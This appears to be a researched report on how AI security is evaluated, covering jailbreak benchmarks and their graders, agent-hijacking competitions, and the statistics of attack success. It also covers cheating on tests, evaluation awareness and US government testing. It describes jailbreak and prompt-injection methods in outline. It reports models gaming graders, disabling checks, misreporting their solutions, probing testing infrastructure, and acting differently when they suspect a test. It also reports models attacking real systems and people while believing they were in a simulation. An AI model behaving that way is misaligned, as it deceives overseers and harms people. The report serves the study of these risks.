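MLCommons planned to release v1.0 in the first quarter of 2026, with better graders and a public leaderboard of named systems. In February it released v0.7, which contains no scores and which MLCommons (2026) described in its summary as "not a Benchmark release". In mid-2026, its overview of the AILuminate family still listed the v0.5 draft as the jailbreak benchmark.

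*A Robust, Defensible, and Reproducible Methodology for Benchmarking Single-Turn Jailbreak Attacks* (Maple, Tapwal et al., 2026) explains the lack of scores. Nobody had checked the grader's reliability separately for each type of attack, so a failure could reflect a weak model or a grader that misjudges answers to that type of attack. The paper rightly concludes that publishing comparative results under those conditions "would risk misleading interpretation", and this applies to the v0.5 averages too.

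The v0.7 paper also criticises v0.5 for grouping attacks under loose descriptive labels, which made it hard to tell which kinds of manipulation a model resisted. If one release contains more role-play prompts than the next, a model may seem to improve when only the mix has changed. The new scheme sorts attacks by how they manipulate the model and assigns every prompt to exactly one category. For v1.0, Maple and colleagues want attack code that others can audit, a sampling plan based on these categories, and grader error rates for each family of attacks.

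### What a reliable jailbreak costs

For its July 2026 leaderboard, FAR.AI priced a reliable jailbreak from the attacker's perspective. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek et al., 2026) explains how FAR.AI arrived at the prices.

The researchers broke known jailbreaks down into 67 static techniques, which do not adapt to the model's replies. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request itself. One, for example, gives the model a made-up technical manual and asks it to fill in the missing chapter. The other 44 add elements such as a persona, invented examples of earlier compliance, an encoding or a scripted follow-up question. These techniques combine into more than 100 million possible attacks. The researchers drew 1,000 at random, and an experienced red-teamer put together another 500.

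The attacks had to extract answers to 360 attacker goals, 72 in each of five domains: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosives, and cyber. Half the goals are technical requests that are dangerous in themselves, and outside specialists reviewed these. The other half are less technical and more openly harmful. To save money, the team first tried each attack on eight goals in a domain and dropped it if it worked on fewer than four. They tried the remaining attacks on 24 new goals, and those that worked on at least half went on to the full 72. An attack that succeeded on at least 75% of the 72 counted as a universal jailbreak for that model and domain.

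| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random attacks | Among 500 expert attacks | Cost per universal jailbreak by random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated above $14,000 |

FAR.AI calculated the $58 and $278 averages by dividing the money it spent on the search by the number of jailbreaks it found. A second estimate is for an attacker who wants only one jailbreak. It multiplies the price of a query by the number of attacks tried before one works and the number of queries used on each. This attacker tests every attack on eight requests, then confirms the promising ones on about 100. The estimate also discounts near-duplicates, because ten variants of one trick expose a model less than ten separate tricks do.

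By this method, a universal jailbreak costs between $102 and $206 for Grok 4.5 and between $307 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro, depending on the domain. An attacker who skips the cheap first test would pay up to $954 for Grok and $6,200 for Gemini. The prices therefore depend a good deal on assumptions about the attacker, including that they have FAR.AI's tools for free. The models' ranking, however, stayed the same at every setting the team tried.

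The $14,000 figure comes from the second method and a statistical rule. If none of 1,000 random attacks works, one can be 95% confident that fewer than about three in 1,000 attacks of that kind would work. The figure doesn't apply to other kinds of attack. FAR.AI's claim of a more than hundredfold spread compares $58 from the first method with $14,000 from the second. On the second method alone, the strong models cost at least 69 to 139 times as much to break as Grok 4.5, again depending on the domain, so the claim is roughly right.

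Biology is an exception to the pattern. Random search found no universal jailbreak in biology for any of the four models, and expert attacks also found none for Grok 4.5. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* still describes a $58 attack on Grok that extracted harmful information "across every domain we tested". The technical results do not support this claim if it means reliable extraction.

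FAR.AI's grader is also a language model, but it gives three scores, for compliance, relevance and how much of the expected harmful content an answer contains. An answer must pass all three to count as a success. The team compared the grader with human labels on 600 responses and reported how many responses each error rate was based on. The grader wrongly flagged 2.3% of the harmless responses and missed 23.6% of the real jailbreaks. These rates make the grader look slightly more accurate than it is, because the team rechecked only the 84 cases where grader and human disagreed, which could only increase agreement. Before the recheck, the rates were 2.9% and 28.5%.

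With this grader, a true success rate of 10% would appear as 9.7%, compared with 35% under the MLCommons grader. However, it understates high success rates. An attack that worked on 75% of goals would score about 58%, and at average error rates an attack would have to work on about 98% of goals to count as universal. The totals for Grok and Gemini are therefore probably too low. The grader is very unlikely to count an attack as universal against a model that refused everything, because it would have to misgrade 54 of 72 refusals in one domain as successes.

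The scores of zero for Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol are less certain. Human labellers found no real jailbreaks among 200 responses from the earlier Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5, so the team could not measure how often its grader misses real jailbreaks on models like these.

These results describe models as FAR.AI tested them between late June and mid-July 2026. FAR.AI also tested some predecessors. It found no universal jailbreaks for Claude Opus 4.8 or GPT-5.5, while Grok 4.5 did worse overall than Grok 4.3 under random search, despite closing a weakness in biology. FAR.AI plans to update the leaderboard with each major release.

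The Minimal Standard for Safeguards turns the test into a requirement. A model's safeguards should ensure that "no known or readily discoverable instance of these jailbreaks" can reliably produce usable help in the five domains. FAR.AI argues that any developer can meet this standard with publicly described defences that competitors already use, and suggests that governments could require it when they buy AI. An assessor can fail a model by producing one universal jailbreak. A pass is harder to define, because "readily discoverable" sets no minimum for how long the assessor must search. A procurement contract would need to set one, such as 1,500 attacks from the published families.

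Even a clear pass would not cover adaptive attacks, which FAR.AI postponed because they cost too much to run at this scale. FAR.AI also tested models only through a chat interface, and MLCommons excludes instructions that arrive through outside material. A buyer of the email agent would therefore learn nothing from either benchmark about whether a planted email can hijack it.

### NIST's tests on unseen data

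Another weakness of benchmarks is that a model may have trained on the test questions. NIST launched a programme in July 2026 to address this. In its road map for the AI Technology Evaluation, NIST (2026) offers to act as a neutral third party that runs models on unreleased data. Data owners contribute a private dataset and a task, developers volunteer their models, and NIST scores all the models with the same measures. A public leaderboard will name each model and show the uncertainty in its scores.

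The programme has not covered security so far. According to NIST's *FAQs*, the first three tasks concern quantum dots, genomics data and events in videos. The programme began with results from one model and will accept a very limited number of additional tests in its first phase. NIST also warns against expecting similar performance on new data and does not endorse any product it tests.

The road map does not rule out a security test. A bank could contribute private hostile emails, for example, and models would have to summarise them without following their instructions. The format would suit such a test because developers bring their models to NIST's data, whereas testing a closed model through the developer's own service sends every secret prompt through the developer's computers. However, a company's safeguards often include filters outside the model, so a developer would have to submit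 the whole system for the result to apply to what customers use.

### Publishing or withholding the test items

Developers can train against published attack prompts, and attackers can use them too. FAR.AI rewrote public jailbreaks instead of copying them because it expected companies to have blocked the well-known wordings. A benchmark made of famous prompts would mostly measure how closely a developer keeps up with publicly shared jailbreaks.

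MLCommons withheld the v0.5 attacks and the names of the papers they came from, although it described the attacks privately to the owners of the tested systems. Outsiders therefore can't judge whether the attacks are realistic or whether a rewritten prompt is still a request for anything harmful. The same problem arises in government. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that US officials declined to produce key documents about their voluntary testing scheme.

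The v0.5 draft combined secret attacks with public seeds, which may distort the Resilience Gap. A developer could have trained its model to refuse the 1,200 seeds as written. The model would then do well in the plain round but lose some of that advantage once the generator rewrote the prompts, making it seem unusually fragile under attack. MLCommons intends to use hidden seeds in v1.0.

Its older safety benchmark has a better arrangement, with 12,000 public practice prompts in each language and another 12,000 private ones for the official test. Outsiders can check the quality of the practice prompts, and a system that does much better on them than on the private set has probably been tuned to them. FAR.AI instead publishes a redacted report and lets governments, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers request the full one. This allows some expert checking, but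 it also gives the attacks to the companies under test, so a better score next time may partly show that they blocked these particular attacks.

Much of the information outsiders need to check a benchmark's scores is harmless to publish. The error calculations above required only the grader's error rates and the scoring rules, not the attack prompts. A benchmark that keeps its prompts secret should publish at least those rates and rules, with separate error rates for each type of attack and each system. It could also release old prompts once it has replaced them.

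### Naming the systems

MLCommons does not name systems in benchmarks still in development, so its results page lists "De-Identified System 1" to "De-Identified System 39". A buyer cannot use that list to choose a product, and a developer with weak safeguards avoids embarrassment. Goel and colleagues argue that the most secure companies have little incentive to improve further without good independent measurement, and anonymous results do not provide that incentive.

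Anonymity was still the right choice for v0.5. Its grader can give a perfect system and a very unsafe one the same grade, so named results could have driven customers from a careful company to a careless one. FAR.AI had better grounds for naming the models it broke, because its grader rarely raises false alarms and its 75% bar makes a mistaken failure very unlikely. It also gave the companies the unredacted report before publication so they could correct factual errors. But a company can also advertise a leaderboard result showing no universal jailbreaks in its model, and any that were missed would go unnoticed.

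## Why a good test result may not hold in use

In the summer of 2026, FAR.AI ran 1,500 static attacks on one version of Claude Fable 5 and found no universal jailbreak. A customer wants to know how the product will behave in real use, and a good test result may not predict that. Attackers keep inventing new attacks, and updates change the product. A model may also have cheated on the test, or recognised it and behaved differently.

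### Attackers who adapt

*Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, published in January 2025 by the US institute now called CAISI, shows how much a result depends on the attacks that testers choose. It describes experiments with AgentDojo, an open-source test from ETH Zurich that plants hostile instructions for an agent in four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, the messaging service Slack and banking. The agent ran on the October 2024 version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet, one of the models that had best resisted AgentDojo's standard attacks.

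The strongest standard attack worked 11% of the time against Anthropic's updated model. The staff then worked with red-teamers at UK AISI to write new attacks for this model. They developed the attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others, so the attacks could not succeed merely by fitting the practice tasks. The strongest new attack worked 81% of the time, and the new attacks also succeeded in the other three settings. The update had made the model much more resistant than its predecessor to attacks that testers already knew, but this improvement did not extend to attacks written for the updated model.

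*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) retested 12 published defences against jailbreaks and prompt injection. Most of the defences had near-zero attack success rates in their inventors' own tests. The retests used adaptive attacks, in which the attacker tries a prompt, scores the result and uses the score to write the next one. Software ran some of these attacks, and more than 500 people attempted others in an online competition. The adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the defences.

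Two of the defences would appeal to the maker of an email agent. One marks the trusted text so the model pays more attention to it, and the other repeats the user's request after the untrusted material. AgentDojo's standard attacks succeeded as little as 1% of the time against them, but an automated search for better attacks succeeded more than 95% of the time against both. Nasr and colleagues assumed an attacker with plenty of computing power and chose the method they thought most likely to break each defence, so their results show that the defences can fail, but not how much a real attacker would have to spend.

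Public competitions bring in many more human attackers. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025) reports on one that Gray Swan held in March and April 2025, with $171,800 in prizes. Almost 2,000 people made about 1.8 million attempts against agents built on 22 frontier models, in 44 simulated jobs. More than 60,000 attempts succeeded, and participants got every model to break its rules in every scenario. Instructions hidden in material the agent read succeeded 27.1% of the time, compared with 5.7% for attacks typed directly into the chat.

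The organisers calculated those percentages by dividing successes by user sessions, and one session can presumably contain many attempts. As a share of all 1.8 million attempts, the 62,000 successes are only 3.4%. A buyer therefore cannot directly compare the 27.1% with a rate per attempt from another test.

The organisers also built a benchmark from 4,700 of the best attacks and ran it on 19 models, including some that had not been in the competition. The models broke their rules in 20% to 60% of scenarios with one query per scenario, and most failed in nearly all scenarios with ten. Every attack had already worked on some model, so these figures apply to an attacker who starts with a good collection of attacks.

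Gray Swan later ran a competition focused on hijacking, together with UK AISI and several developers, and CAISI helped to analyse the data. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 participants made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and that 8,648 attempts succeeded. Participants hijacked every model at least once. The success rate per attempt ranged from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

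In most scenarios, an attack counted only if the agent carried out the harmful action and also hid this from the user in its reply. Hidden attacks are more dangerous, but this rule makes the agents look safer than they were. If an email agent pays a fraudulent invoice, the customer loses the money even if the agent mentions the payment afterwards. Gemini took the harmful action in about 16% of attempts, but its published rate is 8.5% because only about 53% of those attempts also met the conditions for its reply. For Claude Opus 4.5, that share was 23.7%, so its published rate of 0.5% implies that it took the harmful action in about 2% of attempts.

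The competition also made the attackers' job easier by letting them see the whole conversation before they wrote their attack and know exactly which action to trigger. A real attacker would usually have to guess both. Dziemian and colleagues call their rates an upper bound on vulnerability to single-turn attacks. That seems too strong, because participants had to hide the action and more skilled attackers might have done better.

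After the competition, the researchers reran 2,679 of the successful attacks on all the models. None of the attacks that broke Qwen3 VL 235B, an open-weight model, worked on Claude Opus 4.5. But the 44 attacks that broke Opus 4.5 worked on the other models 44% to 81% of the time, depending on the model. A laboratory that collected its hostile emails by attacking a weak model could therefore give a strong model a perfect score without learning how the strong model handles attacks written for it.

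### Success rates over many attempts

Suppose each attempt on the email agent has the same chance *p* of success, and no attempt affects another. An attacker who makes *n* attempts then succeeds at least once with probability 1 − (1 − *p*)ⁿ.

The same reasoning limits what a tester can conclude from seeing no successes. If the true rate is 1%, the chance of seeing no success in 300 independent trials is 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%. Seeing no success in 300 trials therefore rules out only rates above about 1%, at 95% confidence. The last column of the table shows how many trials without a success are needed to rule out rates above each one listed.

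| Success rate per attempt | At least one success in 10 attempts | In 100 attempts | In 1,000 attempts | Clean trials needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | Over 99.9% | 299 |
| 0.5% | 4.9% | 39% | 99.3% | 598 |
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 63% | 2,995 |
| 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 29,956 |

To claim that an attacker who sends 100 hostile emails has at most a 1% chance of success, the email agent's maker needs about 30,000 trials with no successful attacks. Few published tests of a single product are that large.

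Real attempts are not independent, however. CAISI repeated attacks on five harmful tasks 25 times each, and the average success rate rose from 57% to 80%. If each attempt had an independent 57% chance of success, the rate would have risen to almost exactly 100%. Some tasks were much harder to trigger than others, and repeating an attack that the agent reliably resists adds little. The tasks also differed in how much harm they would cause, which the average does not reflect. The agent often ran a malicious program when told to, which could give an attacker control of the user's computer. It rarely completed a long sequence of stealing files, deleting them and demanding a ransom, but doing so would be much worse for the user than sending a harmless email to a stranger.

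An average attack success rate of 1% can describe two different agents. One has a 1% chance of obeying any hostile email each time it is sent. The other always obeys certain hostile emails, one in every hundred, and never obeys the rest. Resending a failed email to the second agent is useless, but an attacker who finds one that works can use it on every customer who has that agent.

The hijacking competition suggests that real agents are somewhere in between. Successes against every model rose roughly in proportion to attempts, so participants were not running out of ideas. Yet nobody succeeded against Claude Opus 4.5 in 24 of the 37 scenarios that counted towards the results. But one attack template worked with only small changes in 21 scenarios and across nine models. Applying the formula to an average rate therefore overstates the danger in a typical scenario and understates it in the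 weakest ones.

Repeated trials can also make a clean result look stronger than it is. If a laboratory runs ten hostile emails 30 times each, it has 300 trials but only ten different attacks. For estimating whether an eleventh email would work, the sample size is closer to ten than to 300, and zero successes out of ten is compatible with a success rate of up to 26%. That estimate also assumes that future attacks resemble the ones in the test, so it does not cover an attacker who invents a new kind.

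An attack's chance of success also changes as attackers and defenders learn. An attacker who studies each failure is more likely to succeed on the next attempt, but a company that notices the failures can block the sender.

A good test report should give the number of different attacks, the number of attempts with each, the results for each harmful task, and how much the attackers could learn between attempts. Testing also has to continue as attacks improve. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from the developer Reflection, lists further rounds of the hijacking competition through August 2026, and a three-week public bounty for attacks on agents as companies deploy them.

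Competitions cannot provide a stable attack success rate. Participants choose which models and scenarios to attack, a few skilled people produce a large share of the successes, and the organisers change the scenarios between rounds. If the success rate against a model falls from 2% to 1%, the model may have improved, or the best attackers may not have taken part. Dziemian and colleagues warn against treating their absolute rates as measures of security in deployment. Their ranking of models is more useful because it stayed largely stable throughout the competition.

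### Changes to the product after the test

A test result applies to the system the evaluators tested, which includes more than the model. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) uses "harness" for the software that surrounds a model and gives it prompts, tools, memory and the chance to retry. OpenAI wants evaluators to report the model, its reasoning setting, the harness, the tools, the safeguards and the budget, such as the number of attempts, the running time and the amount of text the model may process.

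OpenAI argues that the right test set-up depends on the claim being tested. To compare two models, testers should use the same tasks, scoring and budget for both. To find out what a model can do at its best, they should use the strongest set-up that a capable user could reasonably build. To test safeguards, they should use the strongest credible attack by the kind of adversary the claim is about, within a stated budget.

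In a UK AISI test of hacking skills, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the small units of text that models process) improved performance by up to 59%. Performance was still rising at the highest budget, so the score was a lower bound on the model's ability. UK AISI also found a universal jailbreak for cyber requests to GPT-5.5 and built a custom harness that kept it working over long agent tasks. OpenAI concludes that a test using only simple prompts would support a much narrower claim.

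Safeguards can differ even when the model is the same. In September 2026, Anthropic released one model as both Claude Fable 5.1, for general use, and Claude Mythos 5.1, for vetted users. Mythos 5.1 has more permissive safeguards in biology and cybersecurity, so a jailbreak result for Fable 5.1 does not apply to it. A result for Fable 5 may not hold for Fable 5.1 either, because Anthropic adjusted the filters to block fewer harmless requests. Someone would have to repeat the jailbreak tests to find out whether that change also let more harmful requests through.

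Fable 5 came out in June, Fable 5.1 in September and Fable 5.2 in November. A laboratory that needed three months for a thorough test would have finished each report at about the time the next version came out.

A new version of a model may be more or less secure than the one tested. When Dziemian and colleagues reran their collected attacks, 45% worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and 16% on Gemini 3 Pro. FAR.AI found Grok 4.5 easier to jailbreak overall than Grok 4.3. Results also depend on a model's settings. The same attacks worked 30% of the time on Kimi K2 with step-by-step reasoning and 35% without it. The hijacking competition ran most models without such reasoning, so the 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 was measured in a mode that a customer of the email agent might never use.

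The obvious remedy is to name the exact configuration in every report and test again when it changes. When METR, a non-profit that measures AI capabilities, expanded its tasks and moved to new testing software, it announced the change and re-evaluated models under the new set-up so that differences between scores would reflect the models and not the software.

Retesting every small update would cost too much, and OpenAI's playbook has no rule for how large a change must be before an old result no longer applies. The maker of a hosted agent can also change a filter without its customers noticing. Certificates often require periodic retesting, which limits how old a result can get, but an update may still go untested until the next scheduled test. As a workable compromise, the maker could report every change to the model, tools or safeguards, and the laboratory could rerun a small set of attacks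 each time, then repeat the full test if the results changed noticeably.

OpenAI also asks evaluators to include a baseline run with Codex, its own coding agent, when they test its models' capabilities. This brings the test closer to what customers use, but gives OpenAI some influence over the set-up. An outside laboratory can limit that influence by also running the test with its own harness and publishing both results.

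### Cheating on the test

A model can also get a high score without doing what the test is supposed to measure. In *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, Hamin and Edelman define cheating as exploiting a gap between what a task is intended to measure and how the testers implemented it. They built a tool to search CAISI's old test transcripts for examples and sorted them into two types. In "solution contamination", the model gets information that reveals the answer. In "grader gaming", it meets the automatic scorer's criteria without doing the intended task.

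In Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles, models searched the internet for published answers and walkthroughs. In SWE-bench Verified, a set of software repair tasks, some looked up later versions of the code and others disabled the checks their repair had to pass. Models succeeded by these methods in 0.1% to 0.3% of the logs. In 4.8% of the logs from CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, models succeeded by crashing the target server with a generic attack instead of exploiting the particular vulnerability the task specified. CAISI treats these rates as lower bounds.

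Cheating can considerably change a test's main result. METR estimates a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete with a given reliability, measured by how long the task takes a human. According to OpenAI, METR's first estimate for GPT-5.4 was about 13 hours. Human reviewers found that the model had exploited shortcuts in some of the tasks it appeared to have solved. Without those successes, the estimate fell to about six hours.

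The effect of such errors depends on the security claim. If a developer argues that its model is too weak to carry out serious cyberattacks, a score inflated by cheating overstates the danger, which is the safer direction for an error. If a company sells an agent that finds software vulnerabilities, the same error makes the product look better than it is. The details of an error can also be informative. For example, a model that crashes a server instead of showing the intended skill has still carried out an attack.

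Poor scoring can make a defence look stronger than it is, even when nobody cheats. If the email agent breaks down before it opens the hostile message, a careless scorer may record that it resisted the attack. A tester should therefore check that the agent read the message and could do its ordinary work. Such faults are common enough that OpenAI wants evaluators to treat them as a standard risk, and CAISI's staff had to fix several bugs in AgentDojo's scenarios during their hijacking experiments.

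A configuration mistake at UK AISI made a hacking task impossible to solve. AISI reports that the model kept trying to cheat and ran code on an outside internet service in an attempt to reach the institute's testing infrastructure. This set off a security alert but did no damage. The task could not measure hacking skill, but it gave the institute unplanned evidence about containment.

Hamin and Edelman recommend reading transcripts with the help of AI tools, closing loopholes, stating the rules in the prompt, and agreeing for each benchmark which tools and information models may use. Each of these measures has drawbacks. UK AISI checked its cheating detector against known examples and still expects it to miss some cases. Removing internet access stops a model from looking up answers, but real attackers have internet access. UK AISI had given its agents access for that reason before it tightened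 its controls (AISI, *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities*, 2026).

The wording of a prompt may change the behaviour that the tester wants to observe. *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) describes giving Claude Fable 5.2 a task designed to tempt it into a shortcut. The model took the shortcut in 34% of runs. When the prompt began with a line saying that the environment was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour, the rate fell to 7%. The same line barely affected Fable 5.1, whose rate went from 57% to 53%. The study took only a couple of days and used an obviously artificial task, and its author calls the findings very tentative. But they suggest that telling the newer model it is being tested could make it look much more honest than it would be in use.

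The same post shows why a quick human review may miss cheating. The automatic graders flagged some of Fable 5.2's runs, and peralice at first thought the graders were wrong. But the model had misdescribed its solutions, giving numbers that differed from those in its code. A reviewer who read only the model's account would have cleared those runs.

### Models that recognise a test

A model can also recognise a test without being told. UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) reported that, in the institute's pre-release testing, a version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, a test of whether a model behaves as its developer intends. 凤凰网's *AI学会"心算"还能躲监控？* (2026), a Chinese news report on the findings, said that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading that reasoning.

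A model that considers whether it is in a test may conclude that it isn't, or may conclude that it is and behave no differently. Anthropic's own audit came closer to measuring an effect. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) describes how an investigator with access to the model's internal activity reviewed transcripts of Mythos 5.2. In 43% of them, the model appeared to treat the situation as a test and to let this shape a substantive choice. The figure for Claude Opus 5.5 was 36%. As cheema rightly objects, Anthropic did not report how much the choices changed or whether they became safer, which readers need to know to correct the results.

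A model can also recognise that it is being tested without saying so. IAPS's *Evaluation Awareness* cites UK AISI tests in which Claude Opus 4.6 correctly identified evaluations 80% of the time but disclosed this in only 2.3% of interactions. Its predecessor identified them less often (72%) but disclosed this more often (11%). A tester who only searched the transcripts for remarks about being tested would have wrongly concluded that evaluation awareness was falling.

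*EvalDetectBench* (2026) explains that a model that thinks it is being tested may behave well because it believes someone is watching, or badly because it believes actions in a simulation have no consequences. The evidence on the size of this effect on behavior is mixed. *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026) cites research in which models that mentioned being tested often behaved more safely. It also cites experiments on open-weight models in which adding or removing such remarks had at most a small effect on the answers.

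*Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, 2026) compares how six models responded to warnings, restrictions and obstacles in OpenAI's safety tests and in similar real use. All six did worse in the tests, so a bad test result can exaggerate how badly a model will behave with customers. Telling a model that it was being evaluated made no significant difference, but telling it the correct objective of the evaluation or an incorrect one moved the results substantially in opposite directions. A model's inference about the purpose of a test may therefore matter more than its detection of the test.

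These findings make test results hard to interpret. Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, put GPT-5.5 in a situation where high scores might lead its developer to block its release. The model still answered almost every question correctly, which suggests that it was not hiding its abilities. But its reasoning showed moderate or stronger signs that it suspected an alignment test in 52% of these samples and in none of the samples from the comparison condition. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an assessment of another frontier model because the model mentioned being tested so often.

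Models may behave differently when a request looks like a test, but this is a much smaller problem for measuring jailbreak resistance. If a model writes usable instructions for a cyberattack, a criminal can use them whether or not the request looked like a test, so a successful jailbreak is clear evidence of a weakness. A failed jailbreak is weaker evidence of resistance, because the model may have refused a request that looked like a benchmark question. A good adaptive test partly corrects for this, because the attacker can keep rewriting the request until it looks ordinary.

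Test awareness is more likely to distort hijacking tests. An agent may identify a simulated inbox as a test from its invented names and resist a hostile email that it would obey in a real inbox. For containment, the effect depends on what the tester is checking. A network inspection can find a hole in a sandbox whether or not the model recognises the test, but that recognition could determine whether the model looks for the hole. Claims about the theft of model weights are hardly affected, because they concern the company's staff and computers.

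A model can do real harm if it wrongly believes it is in a simulation. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four cases in which Claude models broke into real systems, one more than the company had first found. In each case the testers had told the model that it was in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration error had connected it to the internet.

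*Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) examines another such incident, in which Claude Mythos 5 attacked real people during a UK AISI test. In reruns, the model often gave invalid reasons for concluding its targets were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, if asked directly, it said that attacking would harm real people. The researchers recommend treating bad behaviour in a test as important evidence even if the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. This is the right rule, because a model that mistakes a real target for a simulated one can do real damage. Good behaviour is harder to accept as evidence. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that newer models behaved better in this scenario, but that UK AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether training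 or awareness of the test explains the improvement.

One remedy is to make tests more like real use. *Predicting LLM safety before release by simulating deployment* describes an OpenAI method that simulates a new model's release using real conversations with identifying details removed. This gives the model fewer clues that it is in a test. The method works best for ordinary misbehaviour, because everyday conversations contain few skilled attacks. To use it, outside evaluators would need access to customers' conversations, which a developer may refuse for good privacy reasons.

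Researchers can also try to suppress a model's awareness that it is being tested. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) describes an experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test, then adjusted its internal activity so that it behaved during a test as it did with real users. But they knew what difference they had trained into the model, whereas an evaluator of a commercial model does not know what to expect. The method also requires access to the model's internals.

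Access to a model's written reasoning is easier to arrange, and OpenAI has given it to METR and Apollo Research since GPT-5. This access helps only if models write down when they suspect they are being tested, which Claude Opus 4.6 rarely did. OpenAI has also started to track the difference between test results and behaviour in real use. That comparison does not depend on what the model writes, but a developer can make it only once customers are using the product.

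## Testing by the United States government

A government can sometimes test models that private laboratories can't, such as one that is weeks from release or one with the developer's filters switched off. In the United States, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) does most of this testing. CAISI is a small unit within the Department of Commerce's National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

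The Biden administration created the unit as the US AI Safety Institute. In late 2024, the institute and its British counterpart published two joint evaluations, one of Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and one of OpenAI's o1. A few months later, under the Trump administration, the institute faced layoffs. Fortune (2025) quoted the director of the Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, as saying the savings would be "trivial".

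Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick re-established the institute as CAISI in June 2025, according to NIST. The name changed again in 2026, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, or CAISSI. "Super intelligence" is President Trump's preferred term for AI. The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a briefing for members of Congress, describes a matching shift in policy from AI safety (such as aligning models with human values) to AI security (such as protecting them from cyberattacks).

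### Voluntary agreements

No law requires developers to give CAISI their models, so the unit works through voluntary agreements. In the first two, Anthropic and OpenAI promised it access to major new models before and after release. The Congressional Research Service points out that these agreements did not provide for publishing the results or cover other frontier developers. Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026) reported that the Commerce Department announced further agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI in May 2026. The department removed the section about these agreements from its website the same month without explanation, according to Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need*.

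For its *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), CAISI had access to versions of Anthropic's Mythos Preview and Opus 4.8 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 without "system-level safeguards", the filters that surround a model. It used these versions to measure the American models' capabilities, because with the filters on, the models would have refused some hacking tasks and looked weaker than they are. The models still had their refusal training, so their scores may be slightly too low. To test the safeguards themselves, CAISI used the versions that ordinary customers get.

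The developer usually receives the test results and chooses what to disclose to the public. In 2025 CAISI's researchers examined ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that acts on a user's behalf, and found software flaws that OpenAI's engineers at first thought nobody could exploit. The researchers combined these flaws with a hijacking technique and took over another user's agent about half the time. CyberScoop could report this because OpenAI had described it publicly. The finding was valuable because a tester who looked only at the model or only at the ordinary software would probably have missed the attack.

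Transformer notes that OpenAI and Anthropic credit UK AISI with finding several vulnerabilities, and CAISI with none, in the documents they published with GPT-5.6, Mythos and Fable. This is weak evidence that CAISI found nothing, since the developers decide what goes into those documents, but outsiders have little else to judge by.

CAISI also has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys goods and services for the federal government, to support evaluation when agencies buy AI. CAISI is a second party in this work, in ISO/IEC's vocabulary, because it tests for a buyer.

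The test results are not binding either. In June 2026 the government imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 that effectively took both off the market, then worked with the company on the models' security before letting them return. Forlini (2026), in *'Baffling': White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework*, counts this among several government reviews of new models that summer. CAISI seems to have tested Anthropic's model only days before it went offline. According to Transformer, the tests had little influence on the decision, which came out of a contest among presidential advisers, cabinet members and business leaders.

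### Evaluations of Chinese models

CAISI has published much more about Chinese models, as Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to do. The first large report, on the developer DeepSeek, came out on 30 September 2025. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* describes how CAISI compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4) on 19 benchmarks. Some benchmarks were public, and CAISI built others with universities and federal agencies.

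In CAISI's hijacking tests, agents built on R1-0528, the most secure of the DeepSeek models, were on average 12 times as likely as agents built on American frontier models to follow malicious instructions. Hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malicious software and stole login details, all in a simulated environment. The announcement gives only the ratio, so a buyer can't tell how often either group of agents was hijacked. The rates could be 12% and 1%, for example, or 60% and 5%.

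CAISI also tried a well-known jailbreak on plainly malicious requests. R1-0528 complied with 94% of them, while the American reference models complied with only 8%. According to TechRepublic's *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, DeepSeek's models gave detailed answers in 95% to 100% of tests that used public jailbreaks to ask about subjects such as phishing and malware, compared with 5% to 12% for the American models.

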